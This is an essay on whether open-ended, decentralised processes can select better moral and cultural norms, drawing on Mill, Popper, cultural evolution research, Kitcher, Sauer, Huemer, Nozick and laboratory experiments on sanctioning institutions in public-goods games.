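# Can open, decentralised processes select better moral and cultural norms without a fixed destination?

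## The question, and four things to ask of any process that selects norms

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow partly because others expect it and may punish breaches. Norms change, sometimes completely. Two hundred years ago, Chinese families bound the feet of millions of girls, the economy of the United States relied on slavery, and women could not vote. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) starts from changes like these and surveys a debate that philosophers have recently reopened about whether morality improves and, if so, how.

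Few of these changes had a single author. Norms spread or die out as people migrate, argue, imitate one another, defer to people they admire, conquer their neighbours, or raise more children than their neighbours do. Selection here means any process by which some variants (competing norms, practices or institutions) become more common than others. Selection by reasons is the narrower case in which a variant spreads because people understand what counts in its favour.

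Can reasons decide which norms win when many people and groups choose separately and nobody has fixed the end state in advance? Such a process is open-ended, meaning that it has set rules but no set result, like an election or a scientific dispute. People who favour open-ended processes usually hope that they will both select better norms and protect against moral imperialism, which is the imposition of one group's values on others who have not accepted them through their own reasoning. Either benefit can occur without the other, because a conqueror could occasionally impose a better norm, and norms could still get worse in a world where nobody imposes them.

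### Mill's experiments in living

The classic argument for leaving the matter open is in the third chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill had just defended free speech by arguing that people are fallible. Anyone who silences an opinion treats his own certainty as absolute certainty, and gives up the chance to correct errors, which is all that makes human judgment worth trusting. The third chapter applies this argument to conduct. If most of what people believe is at best half true, the same goes for how they live. Mill therefore wanted "different experiments of living", with the worth of each way of life "proved practically" by anyone who cares to try it, at their own risk and without injury to others.

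Mill's case rests on the differences between people as well as their fallibility. To find clothes that fit, people need either a tailor or a large stock to pick from, and Mill saw no reason to think that finding a life that suits them would be any easier. A custom may record real experience and still be wrong for someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. Mill also thought people could learn from the results of trials, but that experience alone was not enough and they needed discussion to work out what a trial had shown. Somebody tries something uncustomary, others see how it goes and argue about it, and in time it becomes apparent which novelties deserve to become customs.

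That is selection by reasons with no fixed destination. But Mill gave much better grounds for permitting experiments than for expecting the best ones to win. He thought that few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them. He also thought his contemporaries chose their norms badly, by asking what people of their own station usually did or, worse, what people of a higher station did. Wherever one class is dominant, he wrote, a large part of the country's morality comes from that class's interests and its sense of superiority. His hope rested on the average person's ability to follow a good example "with his eyes open", but he lacked the evidence to show whether people do so.

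A successful experiment can also make further improvement harder. If one variant wins everywhere, people have nothing left to compare it with, and Mill held that seeing people unlike ourselves is what first draws our attention to our own defects. He was alarmed that schooling, railways and commerce were making the English more alike. He thought Europe had kept improving because its peoples and classes followed many different paths. They did so despite being intolerant of one another. Each would gladly have forced the rest onto its own path, but such attempts mostly failed. The variety Mill prized in Europe therefore owed a good deal to no group being strong enough to end it.

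### Mill's exception

Mill saw that reformers could be as dangerous to liberty as custom is, because they may try to force improvements on an unwilling people. His test case was the Mormons, whom mobs had driven into the American desert. Their polygamy scandalised the British press, and one writer proposed a "civilisade" against them. Mill loathed polygamy and thought it violated the liberty of half the community, yhe denied that any community has a right to force another to be civilised, provided that the Mormons attacked nobody, let the dissatisfied leave, and the sufferers did not ask outsiders for help. Opponents could send missionaries to preach against polygamy, and could resist the doctrine at home by any fair means, which did not include silencing its teachers.

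In the first chapter of the same book, Mill wrote that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided the despot aims to improve them and succeeds. He said that liberty as a principle applies only once people can improve through free and equal discussion, and that until then they should obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they are lucky enough to find one. He thought China had stood still for thousands of years and wrote that any further improvement there must come from foreigners.

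Mill's exception looks indefensible on his own premises, although the passages can be made formally consistent. The Mormons were adults capable of argument, and the exception covers only societies that have not reached that stage, which Mill said all the nations that concerned him had reached long ago. But under the exception the would-be ruler judges who is capable of discussion, a privilege Mill had refused to censors. A despot who rules for his subjects' improvement also shuts down the discussion in which they might have shown him that he was wrong about what would improve them. Nobody can check whether he has succeeded until he has ruled, so requiring success does not protect them.

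Dropping it leaves a harder problem. Mill granted that Mormon women entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs. He explained their choice by custom, which taught women that marriage was the one thing they needed, so that many would rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all. If custom shapes what people consent to, outsiders who stay away may only be protecting the insiders who do the imposing. Moral imperialism as defined above can also happen within a community, when elders impose on the young or husbands on wives.

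The opposite worry is equally relevant. Sauer and colleagues report that some critics object that theorists of moral progress start from changes "most people" would call progress, and so assume a Eurocentric and neo-colonial view of which societies lead. Answering these critics requires an account of what makes one norm better than another, which is a separate subject.

### Popper against the blueprint

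Mill defended variety, and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), by the Austrian philosopher of science Karl Popper, argues against steering society toward a fixed destination. Popper contrasted two kinds of reform. Utopian engineering rebuilds a whole society to a blueprint of the ideal state. Piecemeal engineering changes one institution at a time to relieve a specific problem, such as poverty or unemployment, and readjusts the institution as results come in.

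Popper objects that rebuilding a society to a blueprint takes longer than a generation, and people's ideals shift in that time, so steps towards the old ideal may lead away from the new one. He also held that no rational method can determine the ultimate aim once and for all, so planners who disagree about it must resort to force. That is too strong as stated, because people with different ultimate ends bargain and compromise every day. The objection is stronger against a plan that cannot proceed without a single end, such as a blueprint for a whole society.

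Popper's remaining objections are about knowledge, and they are the most persuasive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that sweeping changes have unforeseen consequences, and that central planning concentrates power, which discourages criticism, so the planners lose the reports they need to see what is going wrong. The 1951 review *The Politics of Democracy* quotes Popper's line that a blueprint for the whole of society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Popper also argued against people who claim to foresee the course of history. What people will come to know affects what they will do, and nobody can know today what people will only discover later. This argument carries over to morals fairly well, because whoever fixes the final norms now does so without the arguments that nobody has thought of yet.

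Mill and Popper both trust trial and error, but they put different people in charge of it. Mill's experimenters volunteer to try a whole way of life and bear the consequences themselves. Popper gave as examples a new kind of life insurance, a new tax and a penal reform, and the last two bind people who never volunteered. Piecemeal reform is therefore not necessarily decentralised, since a government can change one institution at a time and impose every change. Popper also raised an objection that applies to many experiments in living. He agreed with the utopians that people would learn little about how socialism works under normal conditions from an experiment in an isolated village. He thought that people learn most by changing one institution and leaving its surroundings alone, since only then can they see how it fits with the others.

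The two kinds of engineering are also hard to tell apart in practice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal at the time. If Popper could misapply his own distinction while the experiments were running, the label is a poor safeguard. It seems safer to ask whether anyone can undo the change, and whether the people who live under it are free to report that it has failed.

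### How norms spread

Neither writer explains in any detail how a successful trial becomes common practice. Researchers on cultural evolution, who study traits that people acquire by social learning, try to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) counts values among these traits, along with practices, skills, beliefs and tools. The basic scheme comes from biology and has three parts: variation, because people invent, misremember and borrow; transmission, because they learn from one another; and selection, because they pass on some variants more than others.

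The analogy with genetic evolution is loose. People learn from friends, teachers and books as well as from parents, and they rework what they learn. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution* points out that they also often innovate with a goal in mind, whereas genetic mutation has none. Reasons can therefore affect both how a norm is designed and whether it spreads, but they may affect only one of these. For example, a reformer may design a rule for excellent reasons, and the rule may then spread only because it is fashionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* also warns that the field's main terms, including "culture", "transmission" and "evolution", are hard to define exactly.

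People decide whom and what to copy in several ways, with different effects on a whole population:

- They copy the majority. This conformity, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, can create and preserve differences between groups. It also makes life hard for any newcomer variant, good or bad.
- They copy the prestigious, meaning people to whom others already defer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rationale of the theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson: it is often hard to see which behaviour actually helps, and prestige can serve as a clue. The clue can fail badly. Prestige copying can also run away with itself and produce ever larger mansions, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares to peacocks' tails.
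- They copy the successful, those who visibly have more wealth, children or victories, and may pick up habits that had nothing to do with the success.
- They judge the content of the variant itself. Reasons work here, but so do other things, since people also favour content that is emotionally striking or about social relationships. A lurid rumour spreads on its content.

A group's norms can spread without being copied if the group outbreeds, absorbs or destroys another. This kind of selection matters a great deal to Friedrich Hayek and Robin Hanson, two economists who write about selection among whole societies. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks cultural evolution is so strong a force that family structures and social institutions result from it rather than from any individual's design. Sauer and colleagues remark that if he is right, individuals may find it almost impossible to steer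 their society towards moral progress on purpose.

### When reason dominates

A small model shows what it would take for Henrich to be wrong in a given case. It is the author's own illustration and not a published result. Let a share p of a population hold norm A while the rest hold norm B. In each period a B-holder meets an A-holder with probability p, and B-holders make up 1 − p of the population, so such meetings occur at a rate p(1 − p). Some of them convert somebody. If r + s is the net fraction that converts B-holders to A, then

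change in p per period ≈ p(1 − p)(r + s)

Here r is the advantage A gets from reasons, and s is the advantage it gets from everything else, including prestige, conformity, force and birth rates. Either can be negative.

Suppose half the population holds A, and A has the better arguments, with r = 0.02. If s = −0.05, the change is 0.25 × (−0.03), so A initially loses 0.75 percentage points a period. If s = −0.01, A initially gains 0.25 points a period. If r and s stay constant, A falls to a tenth of the population after about 73 periods in the first case and rises to nine tenths after about 220 in the second, although its arguments are equally good in both. In the first case the arguments slow A's decline, which would otherwise start at 1.25 points a period, but don't prevent it.

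Reason dominates when the outcome depends on the sign of r, which requires r to be larger in size than s. An outcome can agree with the sign of r without depending on it. Suppose s = +0.05 and A has the better arguments. A wins, but it would also have won with r = −0.02. This difference is easy to forget in hindsight, because a norm that has won usually has good arguments on its side by the time anybody checks.

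Conformity makes s depend on p, because people lean towards whatever most others do. Suppose s = 0.05 × (2p − 1). With r still at 0.02, A shrinks if fewer than 30 per cent of people hold it and grows if more do, so the better norm can lose simply because it started with too few holders. This gives Mill's experimenters a reason to live together, since a norm that would die out among a scattered minority can survive in a community where most people hold it.

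The model's weak point is that the boundary between r and s is hard to draw. A fallacy that persuades people belongs in s, so nobody can estimate r without some view of which considerations really count. The two also mix. Sauer and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer that liberal norms spread because the least biased people tend also to be the most influential. If he is right, a few people follow reasons and many others follow those few. Whether that counts as r or s depends on whether the many would have stopped following if the few had argued badly.

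### Four questions

These distinctions give four questions to put to any case of moral change, or to any proposal for arranging one.

1. What varied? There must have been real alternatives that people could observe, and it matters whether they differed in one institution or in everything at once.

2. What decided which variant spread? Argument is one candidate, next to conformity, prestige, visible success, migration, births and force, and several may have worked together.

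3. Did reasons change the outcome? The test is whether the other variant would have won had the arguments pointed the other way. Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is indirect: whether people changed their minds before or after their interests changed, for instance, or what happened in places under similar pressures where nobody made the argument.

4. Who could impose on whom? The question applies inside a community as much as between communities, and Mill's conditions for the Mormons are a fair place to begin: whether the dissatisfied could leave, whether they could call for help, and whether anyone could silence them.

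## What "better" can mean when no end state is fixed

Saying that a process selects better norms seems to require a standard for what makes a norm better. This is a problem for anyone who favours an open-ended process, because a standard looks like a destination. If "better" means closer to full equality, for instance, then full equality is where everyone ought to end up, so the end state is fixed after all.

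Part of the puzzle is easy to resolve, because a ranking does not need a top. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), points out that parents can see the faults in a child's painting without knowing what a perfect painting would look like. Similarly, 7 is greater than 5 although there is no greatest number.

Comparing societies without a fixed end state still requires a rule, and people can get the rule wrong as easily as the goal. A Victorian who measured progress by the decline of vice could compare any two societies, even if his idea of vice was wrong. So the harder questions are where the rule comes from and whether the people it applies to have any say in it.

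Two similar reforms help to compare philosophers' answers. In 1967 the British Parliament decriminalised private sex between two men aged 21 or over in England and Wales. In 2000 the British government imposed much the same reform by order in five of its Caribbean territories, whose legislatures had been unwilling to pass it. Most philosophers who write about moral progress would welcome both changes, but their theories treat the two differently.

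### Progress from a problem

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher in the tradition of the American pragmatist John Dewey, thinks of progress as progress "from" problems rather than progress "to" a goal. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021) he treats ethics as a technology. In his account, early humans cared about one another enough to live in groups, but not enough to avoid constant trouble, so they invented rules of conduct to reduce it. The rules created new problems, which called for new rules. At each stage people try to solve their current problems, which they can do without picturing a final state.

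In Kitcher's account, as Benedict Lane describes it in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), the participants in an idealised meeting decide what counts as a difficulty. Everyone whom the matter might affect takes part, knows the relevant facts, and treats the others as equals and with sympathy. When somebody asks for relief from a situation and the participants agree that the complaint is urgent, they try out proposals until they find one that everyone affected would endorse. A change is progressive if it would survive an endless series of such meetings.

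The ideal conditions matter a great deal here because counting solved problems cannot distinguish one complaint from another. Before 1967, men who risked prison and blackmail had a complaint, but so did people who regarded homosexuality as the problem and prison as the solution. Sauer discusses a similar difficulty for another pragmatist, Amanda Roth, since forcibly sterilising all minors would solve the problem of teenage pregnancy. Roth replies that a real solution must not create worse problems, and that background values help to determine what counts as a solution. In Kitcher's version, the conditions of the meeting supply those values. People who demanded prison for what men do in private would have trouble sustaining that demand if they had to treat those men as equals. Requiring equal treatment is already a substantial moral standard, although it governs how people decide without fixing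 the outcome.

Sauer also thinks progress can occur without solving a problem. Under one ancient reading of the law of retaliation, a man whose daughter had been raped could rape the rapist's daughter. Modern law punishes the rapist instead. Sauer finds it unclear what problem this change solved, other than that the old rule was wrong. But the old rule was surely a problem for the rapist's daughter, and she would have said so in any discussion that included her.

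Cases where nobody complains are harder for Kitcher. Everyone in a village, including the men who are attracted to men, might believe that such attraction is shameful. Kitcher calls this false consciousness, and he wants societies to review such restrictions periodically even if nobody has challenged them. Lane argues that Kitcher's account doesn't justify these reviews, because if progress starts from problems that people feel, the village has nothing to review. Showing that a belief has a disreputable origin doesn't help either, because the belief might still survive a fair hearing. Lane would rather give up the idea that people have a duty to make progress when nobody complains.

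That is a serious drawback, but Kitcher may be able to avoid it. A man in the village may be miserable without suspecting that any other arrangement is possible. Mill's experiments in living could show him one, and he would then have a complaint. A community that tolerates such experiments, as Kitcher thinks it should, will discover problems that a closed community would miss. This gives anyone who cares about solving problems a reason to want the village open, though it doesn't prove that the village must open itself up.

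### Revising the standard

Many of the politicians who supported the 1967 reform still regarded homosexuality as an affliction. If they had fixed their idea of a perfect society as the goal, they would probably have aimed no further than pity for gay people.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell generalise this worry in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). People have often been wrong about morality, and the biases that misled them persist. Buchanan and Powell therefore treat every account of moral progress as provisional, including their own list of its types, such as better compliance with valid norms and better motives. They rely on what they call open-ended normativity, the human capacity to examine, criticise and revise the norms one lives by, including the standard used to judge them.

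The political philosopher Gerald Gaus poses a dilemma about ideal societies. If an ideal society is close to the present one, people can judge fairly well what living there would be like, but their picture of it probably contains present prejudices. If it is very different, they can't know whether its parts would fit together, whether people would flourish in it, or whether anybody could reach it by decent means. A vaguer ideal avoids both problems but gives no guidance.

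A standard that anyone may revise is hardly a standard unless something distinguishes an improvement from a mere change. Buchanan and Powell answer by describing the conditions under which moral judgments are more reliable. People need good factual information, including about what happens when they follow a norm. They also need discussion that excludes no point of view, knowledge of how norms have changed before, and some protection against predictable bias. Great inequality undermines these conditions, partly because discrimination produces evidence that seems to justify it. Where women get only a rudimentary education, everyday experience seems to confirm that they are less capable. Something similar plausibly happened with homosexuality. The law made openness dangerous, so the gay men the public heard about were often those the police had arrested.

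The complaint is overstated, because these conditions have real content. But some of them are themselves moral achievements. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that a society may have to reduce injustice before it can see how much injustice remains. A very unequal society may then be unable to start, and an outsider may be tempted to reform it first and discuss the reform later, which was Mill's mistake about despotism. Buchanan and Powell prefer small improvements, provided that disadvantaged people get a serious hearing and society tolerates bold experiments in living. They also consider how progress is achieved. Progress without serious moral harm is better than the same progress with it, and people might one day count only the harmless kind as progress. On this view, the Caribbean order could be a real improvement but a worse instance of progress than a local vote for the same law.

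### When the procedure is the standard

Another way to avoid a destination is to let the procedure define what counts as better. John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. If one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, the procedure guarantees equal shares, which are right regardless of the procedure. A criminal trial also aims at an independently right result, but it sometimes convicts the innocent. In fair gambling, no distribution of the winnings is right in advance, so whatever distribution the fair bets produce is fair.

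Lane applies these distinctions to moral progress. A perfect procedure always produces changes that are improvements on independent grounds, and an imperfect one tends to. With a pure procedure, a change counts as progress solely because the procedure produced it. Lane reads Kitcher's meeting as a pure procedure.

The pure view suits an open-ended process perfectly and rules out moral imperialism by definition. On this view, the Caribbean order fails whatever its content, because the islanders did not accept it through a fair conversation. That is hard to believe when we consider a man in the Cayman Islands who no longer risked prison. The 1967 act hardly passes either, because no openly gay member sat in the Parliament that voted for it. The imperfect view fits both cases better, since it allows that both had good results even though one came about through a worse process.

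Suppose a fair-minded meeting voted to bring the prison sentences back. To keep this from counting as progress, Lane requires a theory of progress to fit the paradigm cases, which are changes so clearly progressive that anyone who denied they were progress would seem not to understand the term. Kitcher's examples are the abolitionist, feminist and LGBT+ movements. Lane suggests studying how such changes came about and identifying the procedure they share.

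This looks like judging the procedure by its results, which the pure view was supposed to avoid. Defenders of that view must reply that the cases are only evidence of which procedure is right, just as known weights show a grocer whether a scale is accurate. But this check works only if we can trust the cases, and people in many countries reject the last of Kitcher's examples. Lane also grants that the paradigm cases may have no procedure in common.

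Lane's more serious question is why the results of Kitcher's meeting should matter morally. People have an interest in the meeting because it reduces conflict and makes their plans more likely to succeed. But someone who campaigns against imprisoning gay men does not usually think the point is to make social life smoother. Lane concludes that Kitcher's version is inadequate but that a better one may be possible. Perhaps, on that version, moral facts would resemble facts about money or marriage, which people create by maintaining a shared practice.

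### A direction without a goal

Sauer is more concerned with what drives change. He argues that history is biased towards moral improvement although it has no end state and nobody is steering it. He calls such a process goal-directed, meaning that it tends in some non-arbitrary direction, rather than goal-driven, meaning that a set goal pulls it along.

Sauer's proposed mechanism is cultural evolution, which he thinks favours moral improvement because people are more willing to keep, imitate or move to arrangements that make them better off and treat them more fairly. Institutions then preserve these improvements. His example is the law of medieval Magdeburg, which over 80 cities copied over several centuries. It no longer held a father responsible for a murder his son committed. This was fairer, and it also deterred murderers better because they could not shift the penalty onto relatives.

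The account predicts that a prohibition on homosexuality, which has no tangible benefit, will lose its hold once people live in large, varied societies and see others living differently without disaster. This can happen with very little argument. In the earlier model's terms, much of the push may come from s, which happens to point the same way as r. A city that copies Magdeburg because Magdeburg is rich may not be responding to a reason in the way that a family moving there for its fairer law is.

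The account is weakest where a norm harms only a minority. Sauer expects innovations to spread when they serve a comparatively large number of people, but the heterosexual majority lived comfortably with the prohibition of homosexuality for centuries. He also quotes the philosophers Kelly and Davis, who observe that punishment can stabilise any norm, including cruel and pointless ones. And he argues that social movements improve matters on balance because the unsuccessful ones leave society much as it was, while the successful ones change it. That argument works only if bad movements fail more often than good ones, and whether they do is the question in dispute.

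Sauer knows that people have used theories like his to justify colonial rule. He replies that believing in improvement is very different from believing that some nations may force it on others. He is right, and his theory also gives people less reason to use force than a utopian one does, because it offers no final state so valuable that reaching it would excuse any sacrifice.

### Convergence as evidence

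There may be a destination after all, though nobody chose it. Michael Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), is a moral realist, which means that he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes about them. He holds that liberalism is broadly correct, in a wide sense that covers the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence. His evidence is that over centuries, and in nearly every country, people have turned against slavery, torture and conquest and in favour of democracy and votes for women. (Whether recent survey data show convergence is a separate matter.)

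Huemer argues that rival explanations of moral reform fail. Genes change too slowly to account for it, and if each reform had a separate economic cause, it would be a coincidence that they all fit one coherent outlook. He thinks it more likely that people are gradually coming to see what is true. In his view, the relatively unbiased people who lead reform usually move only a little way from prevailing opinion. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but excluded atheists. Once a society has caught up with one set of reformers, the next can go further. On this account, if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, slavery's injustice made abolition predictable, even though it did not physically push anybody to abolish slavery.

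The history of homosexuality fits the last part of this story well, with toleration first and equality later, but it fits the whole story badly. Huemer himself mentions that people born in ancient Greece would more likely have accepted homosexuality, and that sodomy was a capital offence in the Middle Ages. A general trend can survive one exception, but opinion on this issue moved away from what he regards as the truth and stayed away for more than a thousand years.

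Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts much of the trend, though he suspects that selection bias and a Western perspective exaggerate it. He denies that moral truths are needed to explain it. He argues that the reforms influenced one another, which makes their coherence less of a coincidence. He also points to socialisation, converging technology and economies, lessons from history, and the cooperation problems of a globalising world. Sauer adds that people have been able to reason for a very long time, so that ability cannot explain why the liberal shifts came so late.

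Another cause on Hopster's list is consistency reasoning. People who think that adults' private lives are their own business may notice that they have been making an exception for gay men, and drop it. Huemer would say that seeing no relevant difference between the two cases is itself a moral insight. Sauer replies that people discover empirically that outsiders have the same capacities they respect in members of their own group. This answers only part of the objection, because somebody still has to judge that those capacities are what matters.

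Convergence by itself is weak evidence of truth. Most of the world uses the same calendar, and nobody infers that it is the true one. Hopster's explanation also seems the better of the two, because a few connected causes can produce a coherent set of changes. But reasoning about consistency is a way of selecting norms by reasons, so such selection could have played a large part in these reforms even if Huemer is wrong about moral truth.

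### The circularity objection

One objection to all these accounts is that they flatter the present. People in liberal societies judge the past by liberal standards and find that things have improved. They conclude that the process behind the improvement is reliable, and then cite its reliability in defence of their standards. A cleric in 1300 could have argued in the same way that the pagans had tolerated sodomy and the Church had corrected them, so the process that led to his own opinions was reliable.

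Sauer replies that people also judge old science by current science, and that the choice of moral standards is not arbitrary. He imagines a society of chess players whose rules work well for some people but badly for many others. A few protest and win some poker-like rules. These work better for more people, so people ask for more of them and the neighbours start copying them. The players come to prefer poker through learning, because the new rules grew out of complaints about the old ones.

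The comparison with science helps less than it seems to, because a bridge built on bad physics may fall down whatever the engineers believe, and morality has fewer checks of that kind. The chess story is a better comparison, but the cleric can use it too, since Christian sexual morality grew up inside the Roman world, attracted people who were dissatisfied with the old ways, and spread to the neighbours. Sauer makes a similar objection to philosophers who infer moral facts from experiences of moral conversion, pointing out that people also convert to worse views.

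Huemer compares moral beliefs with his belief that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. He accepts that figure on the word of experts, although trusting local experts would have misled him in most past societies. He still knows the Earth's age because his society's experts used science, which is reliable. In the same way, people can know that slavery is wrong by absorbing that view from their culture, if the culture reached it reliably. This explains how individuals can know things they never worked out, but leaves open whether the culture's views were reliably formed. Huemer's main argument that they were is that liberal views look like the rejection of biases, such as favouring one's own group. The argument has some independent force, since people of every political persuasion object to a referee who favours his own side. But it doesn't settle much on its own, because a conservative can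 answer that reformers have biases too, such as favouring whatever is fashionable in their own class.

A more promising approach is to look for differences between the two sides that both could recognise. We can ask whether the people who changed their minds knew more than those who did not, whether people who had lived under both norms preferred one of them, and whether either norm depended on silencing somebody. The prohibition of homosexuality does badly on the last test, because a man who testified about his own life was confessing to a crime. Its opponents did not need to silence anyone to win, whereas the cleric's Church punished heretics. These tests still assume that people judge better when they know more and hear everyone, but a critic who offers reasons for his objection assumes something similar.

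A trustworthy process should also sometimes show that its supporters are wrong. Buchanan and Powell expect later generations to find serious errors in present-day morality, so a process that always confirmed its users' opinions would be suspect.

### If there are no independent moral truths

Talk of moral progress can still make sense even if Huemer is wrong and no moral truths exist independently of what people would accept under good conditions. Sauer remarks that wheels have improved enormously without becoming more true. Kitcher designed his account of progress to do without such truths, and Buchanan and Powell intend theirs to work whether or not they exist.

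However, the possible errors depend on whether there are independent moral truths. A realist can say that the whole world might deliberate as well as possible, agree, and still be wrong. Without independent truths, being wrong has to mean holding a view that would not survive better information or a fairer hearing. Many views could still be wrong in this sense. The imaginary village is wrong about its gay men if the villagers would drop their norm after seeing how people live elsewhere. But if everyone there, including those men, would keep the norm under the best conditions, then on this view the village is not wrong.

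For a realist, if two communities deliberate well and reach incompatible answers to the same question, at least one has made a mistake. Lane reports that Kitcher allows that different traditions can make different kinds of progress, with a "periphery of pluralism" around a core of ethical truth. Not imprisoning people for private, consensual sex is a plausible candidate for the core, since the prisoner would have a complaint in any tradition. The best legal form for marriage may belong to the periphery. If so, communities may keep differing about it without any of them having failed.

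How people come to accept a norm also matters more if there are no independent moral truths, because what people would accept is then part of what makes a norm right. An imposed norm at least lacks the best evidence that it is right. A realist, by contrast, sees free discussion as a means of finding the truth, and may see little need for it if he is certain that he already has the truth. Rejecting independent truths does not guarantee tolerance, because a person who believes in no moral truths at all may impose his preferences with a clear conscience. It also does not settle the Caribbean case, because the British government could point out that the old law had come from Britain too, and that the men who faced prison had never accepted that law either.

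## Choosing between communities: a laboratory experiment and the kibbutz

A man in the Cayman Islands who objected to the old law against homosexuality could have moved instead of waiting for London to change it. If people can leave communities whose norms they dislike and join others, perhaps nobody has to decide which norms are right for everyone.

### Nozick's filter

Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, developed this idea in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks not, so his utopia is a framework in which people may found communities, recruit for them, join them and leave them. A community may be as strict as its members like, even abolishing private property or requiring daily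 prayer, but the state may not impose such rules on people who have not joined.

Nozick contrasts designing a society with filtering many of them. A designer works out what the best society would be and then builds it, while a filter starts with many candidates and removes the failures. Filtering suits people who know too little to describe what they are looking for. In Nozick's framework, people try out communities, leave the ones they dislike, and found new ones that borrow from the survivors. This gives Mill's experiments in living a selection mechanism, because communities lose their members when nobody wants to stay.

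The framework is also meant to protect against moral imperialism. Nozick distinguishes between imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into their pattern of life, missionary utopians, who would persuade everyone to adopt it, and existential utopians, who only want it to exist somewhere. The framework allows for the missionary and existential kinds, but imperialistic utopians would have to give up forcing their pattern on others.

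Nozick derives all this from an imaginary case in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and its inhabitants can leave by imagining another. Leaving costs nothing, and there is no limit to the alternatives. Real people have to pay to move, they find it hard to learn what life is like elsewhere, and the community they choose may not admit them. Nozick acknowledges most of these difficulties and adds that a community might keep its members ignorant of the alternatives so that they stay.

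The cost of leaving matters in a simple way. Suppose that life in her present community is worth v to a woman, that life in the best alternative that would admit her is worth u, and that leaving costs her e. If she considers only how well her own life will go, she leaves when

u − e > v

A community can be worse for her than the alternative by as much as e and still keep her. Lowering e helps only if u is higher than v. In 1850, a free ticket abroad would not have helped a woman who wanted to vote, because no country would have let her. For the filter to work, people must be able to leave without losing too much, and they must have a better alternative and know about it. Somebody must also be strong enough to stop communities from keeping their members by force.

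Nozick was less firm about people's freedom to leave a community than his framework requires. He thought a free society would allow a man to sell himself into slavery, and so give up that freedom.

### A choice between two groups

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), the economists Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach built something close to Nozick's framework in a laboratory. They put 84 players into seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose one of two institutions, and moving between them cost nothing. Each player then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common project. The experimenters multiplied each institution's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members, including those who had contributed nothing.

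Players in both institutions then received another 20 tokens. In one institution, they kept them. In the other, they saw what each member had contributed and could spend tokens on rewards or punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another player one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away. Players were anonymous and could not recognise one another from one round to the next.

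The payoffs make free riding tempting. If all 12 players are in one institution and 11 contribute everything, the twelfth finishes the first stage with 32 tokens by doing the same, or about 49 by contributing nothing. But if nobody contributes, everyone finishes with 20. Punishment can remove the temptation for a few tokens. If six players spend one token each, the free rider loses 18, slightly more than the 17 he gained.

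Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), give these averages for the original experiment:

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, round 1 | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Share of players, round 30 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Contribution out of 20, round 1 | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Contribution out of 20, round 30 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
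| Earnings, round 1 | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Earnings, round 30 | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Each player can earn at most 52 when everybody contributes fully and nobody spends tokens on sanctions, so by the end the sanctioning institution was working almost perfectly. Gürerk and colleagues describe the other institution as "fully depopulated", a slight exaggeration, since 6 of the 84 players were in it in the last round.

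The 31 players who began in the sanctioning institution earned about five tokens less, on average, than the players who avoided it, and average earnings there stayed lower until about the fifth round. Anyone judging the two institutions by their first results would have discarded the better one. A filter that works too fast can therefore easily remove a good variant, and it needs some people who will put up with losses for a while.

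The players were responding to reasons even if they were simply copying success. They saw the average earnings in both institutions after every round, and the institutions differed only in their rule on sanctions. Popper thought trials should differ in a single respect like this if people are to learn from them. A player who chose the institution with higher earnings was therefore also responding to the effects of the rule. If sanctions had kept earnings low, the players would probably have stayed away. The experiment is about as clear a case of selection by reasons as anyone is likely to find, but only because it left out most of what people argue about, since every player was in the same position and more tokens were better for everyone.

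Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 players in seven European cities. In five of them the results met all the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. In Oxford only 64 per cent of the players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the players under sanctions did not earn significantly more than those without them. Almost all the players in Valencia ended up under sanctions, but they contributed only about half their tokens. In every city a majority chose sanctions in the first round, so the initial aversion to them did not reappear. The researchers warn against extending the result to places with different cultural traditions. They add that the prices of punishment and reward were rather arbitrary, and that nobody yet knows how expensive punishment could become before the advantage disappeared.

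### Saying what the rule is

Players in the original experiment could punish one another but had no way to say what they thought people ought to do. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, gave 128 players in Zurich a choice of four institutions over 20 periods. The first had no punishment. In the second, members could punish one another. The third added a step before contributions, in which each member typed in how many points everyone should contribute and all members saw the average. The fourth kept this step, but only one member could punish, a judge whom the others elected every period. All members shared the cost of the judge's punishments.

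Hardly anyone chose punishment without a stated request, the arrangement economists had studied for almost two decades. In the first period, 37 per cent chose no punishment, 36 per cent chose peer punishment with a request, and most of the rest chose the judge. Within a few periods, almost everyone had left the institution without punishment. About 55 per cent settled under judges and 45 per cent under peer punishment with a request. Members of both institutions contributed about 90 per cent of their points from the start, and were soon contributing nearly all their points.

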